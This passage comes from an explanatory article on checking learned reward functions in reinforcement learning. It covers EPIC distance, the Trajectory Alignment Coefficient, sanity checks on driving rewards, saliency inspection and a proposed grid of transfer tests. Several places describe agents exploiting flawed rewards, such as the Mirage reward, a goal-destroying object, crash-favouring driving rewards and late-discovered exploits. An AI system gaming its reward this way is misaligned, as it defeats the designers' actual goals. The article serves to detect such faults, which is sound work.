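$\|R_A\|_2$ is the typical size of the reward, and $K$ is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. The bound applies even to environments with different physics, but it is loose. With rewards of ±1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible loss is 200. Even if $K = 1$, the bound exceeds 200 when the distance is above 0.125.

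In practice, larger distances can still be informative. The researchers learned rewards in a maze and used them to train new agents, both in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. Agents trained on two rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward did about as well in both mazes as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, did poorly in both.

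The measured distance between a learned reward and the true one depends on which transitions the sample contains. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that is correct except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.02 on random movements and almost 0 on an expert's route, yet agents trained on it failed. The distance rose to 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert movements.

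A broad sample can include transitions outside a learned reward's training data, where its values may be inaccurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's adjustment evaluates the reward on such transitions, and proposes a distance that takes the environment's dynamics into account. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses samples that contain few of the possible transitions.

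None of this measures whether an agent can learn from the reward. In one of Gleave's grid worlds, a reward given only at the goal is at distance 0 from one that guides the agent at every step, but an agent may learn to reach the goal only with the guidance. EPIC can also wrongly indicate a problem when a search deliberately departs from the designer's reward. For example, it would count the useful thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty as a difference from the designer's goal.

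### Agreement with a person's preferences

EPIC needs a correct reward for comparison, which designers rarely have outside benchmarks. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced, needs only a person's preferences between examples of behaviour. It compares these with the order of the examples' returns under the reward:

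$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In the paper's driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. The fourth option is a policy with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, for an average return of 4. The reward ranks this risky policy above staying parked, but a person would probably rank them the other way. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A crash return below −90 would correct the order and raise the coefficient to 1.

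One weakness of the coefficient is that it gives every pair equal weight. In the example, approving a 10% risk of crashing therefore counts as no worse an error than ranking two almost equally good trips in the wrong order.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. When they saw only the rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 example runs, participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they did so 93% of the time. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so the study did not test how well the coefficient works with inconsistent human judgments.

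A sequel by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, using a person's preferences between pairs of video clips. For the six participants who saw the coefficient, agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the second group's average and standard error, both 0.20, imply roughly one complete success and four complete failures, so one more success would have doubled its average.

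The sequel also trains rewards to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient. On Lunar Lander, these rewards led to a success rate of 70%, compared with 50% for a standard preference-learning loss, though the difference could be due to chance. The environment's default reward achieved 100%. A high coefficient on the preferences used in training is no longer independent evidence, so a test needs preferences not used in training.

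Like EPIC, the coefficient is unaffected by potential-based shaping, so it does not measure whether a reward provides enough guidance. It also covers only the behaviour in the examples, so it can miss an exploit that no example contains.

### Checks on driving rewards

Some faults can be found without a full ranking. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2022) proposes eight checks. Five look for definite faults: unsafe shaping, disagreement with clear human preferences, the wrong tolerance for risk, loopholes, and missing goals. The other three look for warning signs: goals counted twice, rewards tuned by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the problem.

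"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applies sanity checks for reward functions to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. One check compares a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. This comparison was possible for nine of the reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash a higher total reward.

The check on risk finds the success probability $p$ at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

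$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

With the returns from Muslimani's example, the break-even point is $0 = 10p - 50(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of finishing a trip without a crash, so $p$ is about 0.83. That reward favours driving even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. If trips are ten kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is about one crash every 55 kilometres.

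Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

A large crash penalty could teach an unskilled agent never to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its correct value as the agent improves. The checks don't test for this problem, so a reward can pass all of them and still be very hard to learn from.

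Some of the checks should be interpreted differently for rewards found by automated search. Every such reward fails the trial-and-error check, and many contain guidance that the shaping check would flag, but both are acceptable in a reward meant to train a particular learner. The checks on preferences and risk are more useful when applied to the outer score, which is supposed to describe the task itself.

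### What a learned reward responds to

Another approach is to examine the learned function itself. An early study, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the reward. It then tested these explanations by altering the image.

In one grid world, a goal appeared in one of two corners and the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching it. The learned reward function matched this in training because the agent covers the goal on arrival, and the function gave a high reward whenever no goal was visible. Its output was still close to 1 when the goal was removed from the image, and close to 0 when the image showed two goals with the agent on one of them.

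Even so, agents trained with the learned reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as agents trained with the true reward, because an agent still earns more by covering one goal than by leaving both in view. In a world with an object that destroys goals, an agent trained with the same reward would learn to seek out that object. Inspection showed that the reward followed the wrong rule, but it could not show where that rule would cause failure.

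In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on the score display. Without the display, the learned reward became much noisier, and agents trained on it scored 540 instead of 712. But agents trained on the true reward also scored lower without the display (934 instead of 1,746), so the drop from 712 to 540 does not show how much the learned reward's reliance on the score hurt performance.

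In later work on learned losses, for example, Lu, Kuba and colleagues replaced their learned drift function with a short formula. Rewards and losses written as formulas or code are easier to inspect, but they still need to be tested in training. A reader can see from DiscoPOP's formula the range in which the loss pushes the learner the wrong way, but a training run is needed to find out whether the learner gets past it.

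### A test grid

A practical test would start with these quick checks, then train new agents while changing one condition at a time. Each condition should also include agents trained with a reference reward or standard loss, since a harder condition can lower every score. The learned function has a problem in any condition where it loses its advantage over the reference.

| Condition | What a failure would suggest |
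|---|---|
| Original conditions, new seeds | The winning score was lucky, or the function works only for an agent that trained alongside it |
| New tasks | The function depends on features of the meta-training tasks |
| New algorithm | It makes up for weaknesses of the original algorithm |
| New architecture | It suits how the original network learns |
| Longer run | It suits early training, or rewards bad behaviour that agents discover late |
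| Altered physics | It encourages behaviour that relies on the original simulator |

For a reward written for a single task, "new tasks" means new layouts, starting positions or goals of the same kind. In the longer training run, a score that levels off suggests a function suited to early training, while one that rises and then falls suggests that the agent has learned to exploit its reward.

Suppose the search trained 40 agents for one million steps each. The test compares the winner with one reference. It uses ten runs of each in every condition except new tasks, which has ten tasks with two runs each. The longer runs last ten million steps.

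| Condition | Runs for both functions | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 20 | 20 million |
| New tasks | 40 | 40 million |
| New algorithm | 20 | 20 million |
| New architecture | 20 | 20 million |
| Longer run | 20 | 200 million |
| Altered physics | 20 | 20 million |
| Total | 140 | 320 million |

The test therefore takes eight times as many steps as the search, mostly because of the longer runs. Shortening those runs to three million steps would reduce the total to 180 million.

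Ten runs are enough to detect only large differences. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two ten-run averages has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.18. Halving that margin takes four times as many runs. With six independent comparisons, there is also about a 26% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 95% level when no real difference exists.

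A new algorithm or architecture also needs suitable settings, or bad tuning will look like a bad reward. Both functions should get the same amount of tuning. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) evaluated each reward with 540 runs, covering three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten seeds. That many runs is practical in a small grid world but not in most robot simulations.

Changing one condition at a time can miss failures that appear only when two conditions change together, such as an exploit that only a stronger algorithm finds in a longer run. Testing all 32 combinations of the five changes, with ten runs for each function, would take 640 runs even with only one new task. Adding a single condition that makes all five changes at once would take far fewer runs.

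To catch a faulty outer score, people also need to watch the trained agents and try simple scripted policies, like those that exposed the flaw in the humanoid walking reward. If a team revises its reward after a failure, the condition that revealed the failure becomes part of the search, so the team should keep some tasks and at least one algorithm unused until it has made its last change.
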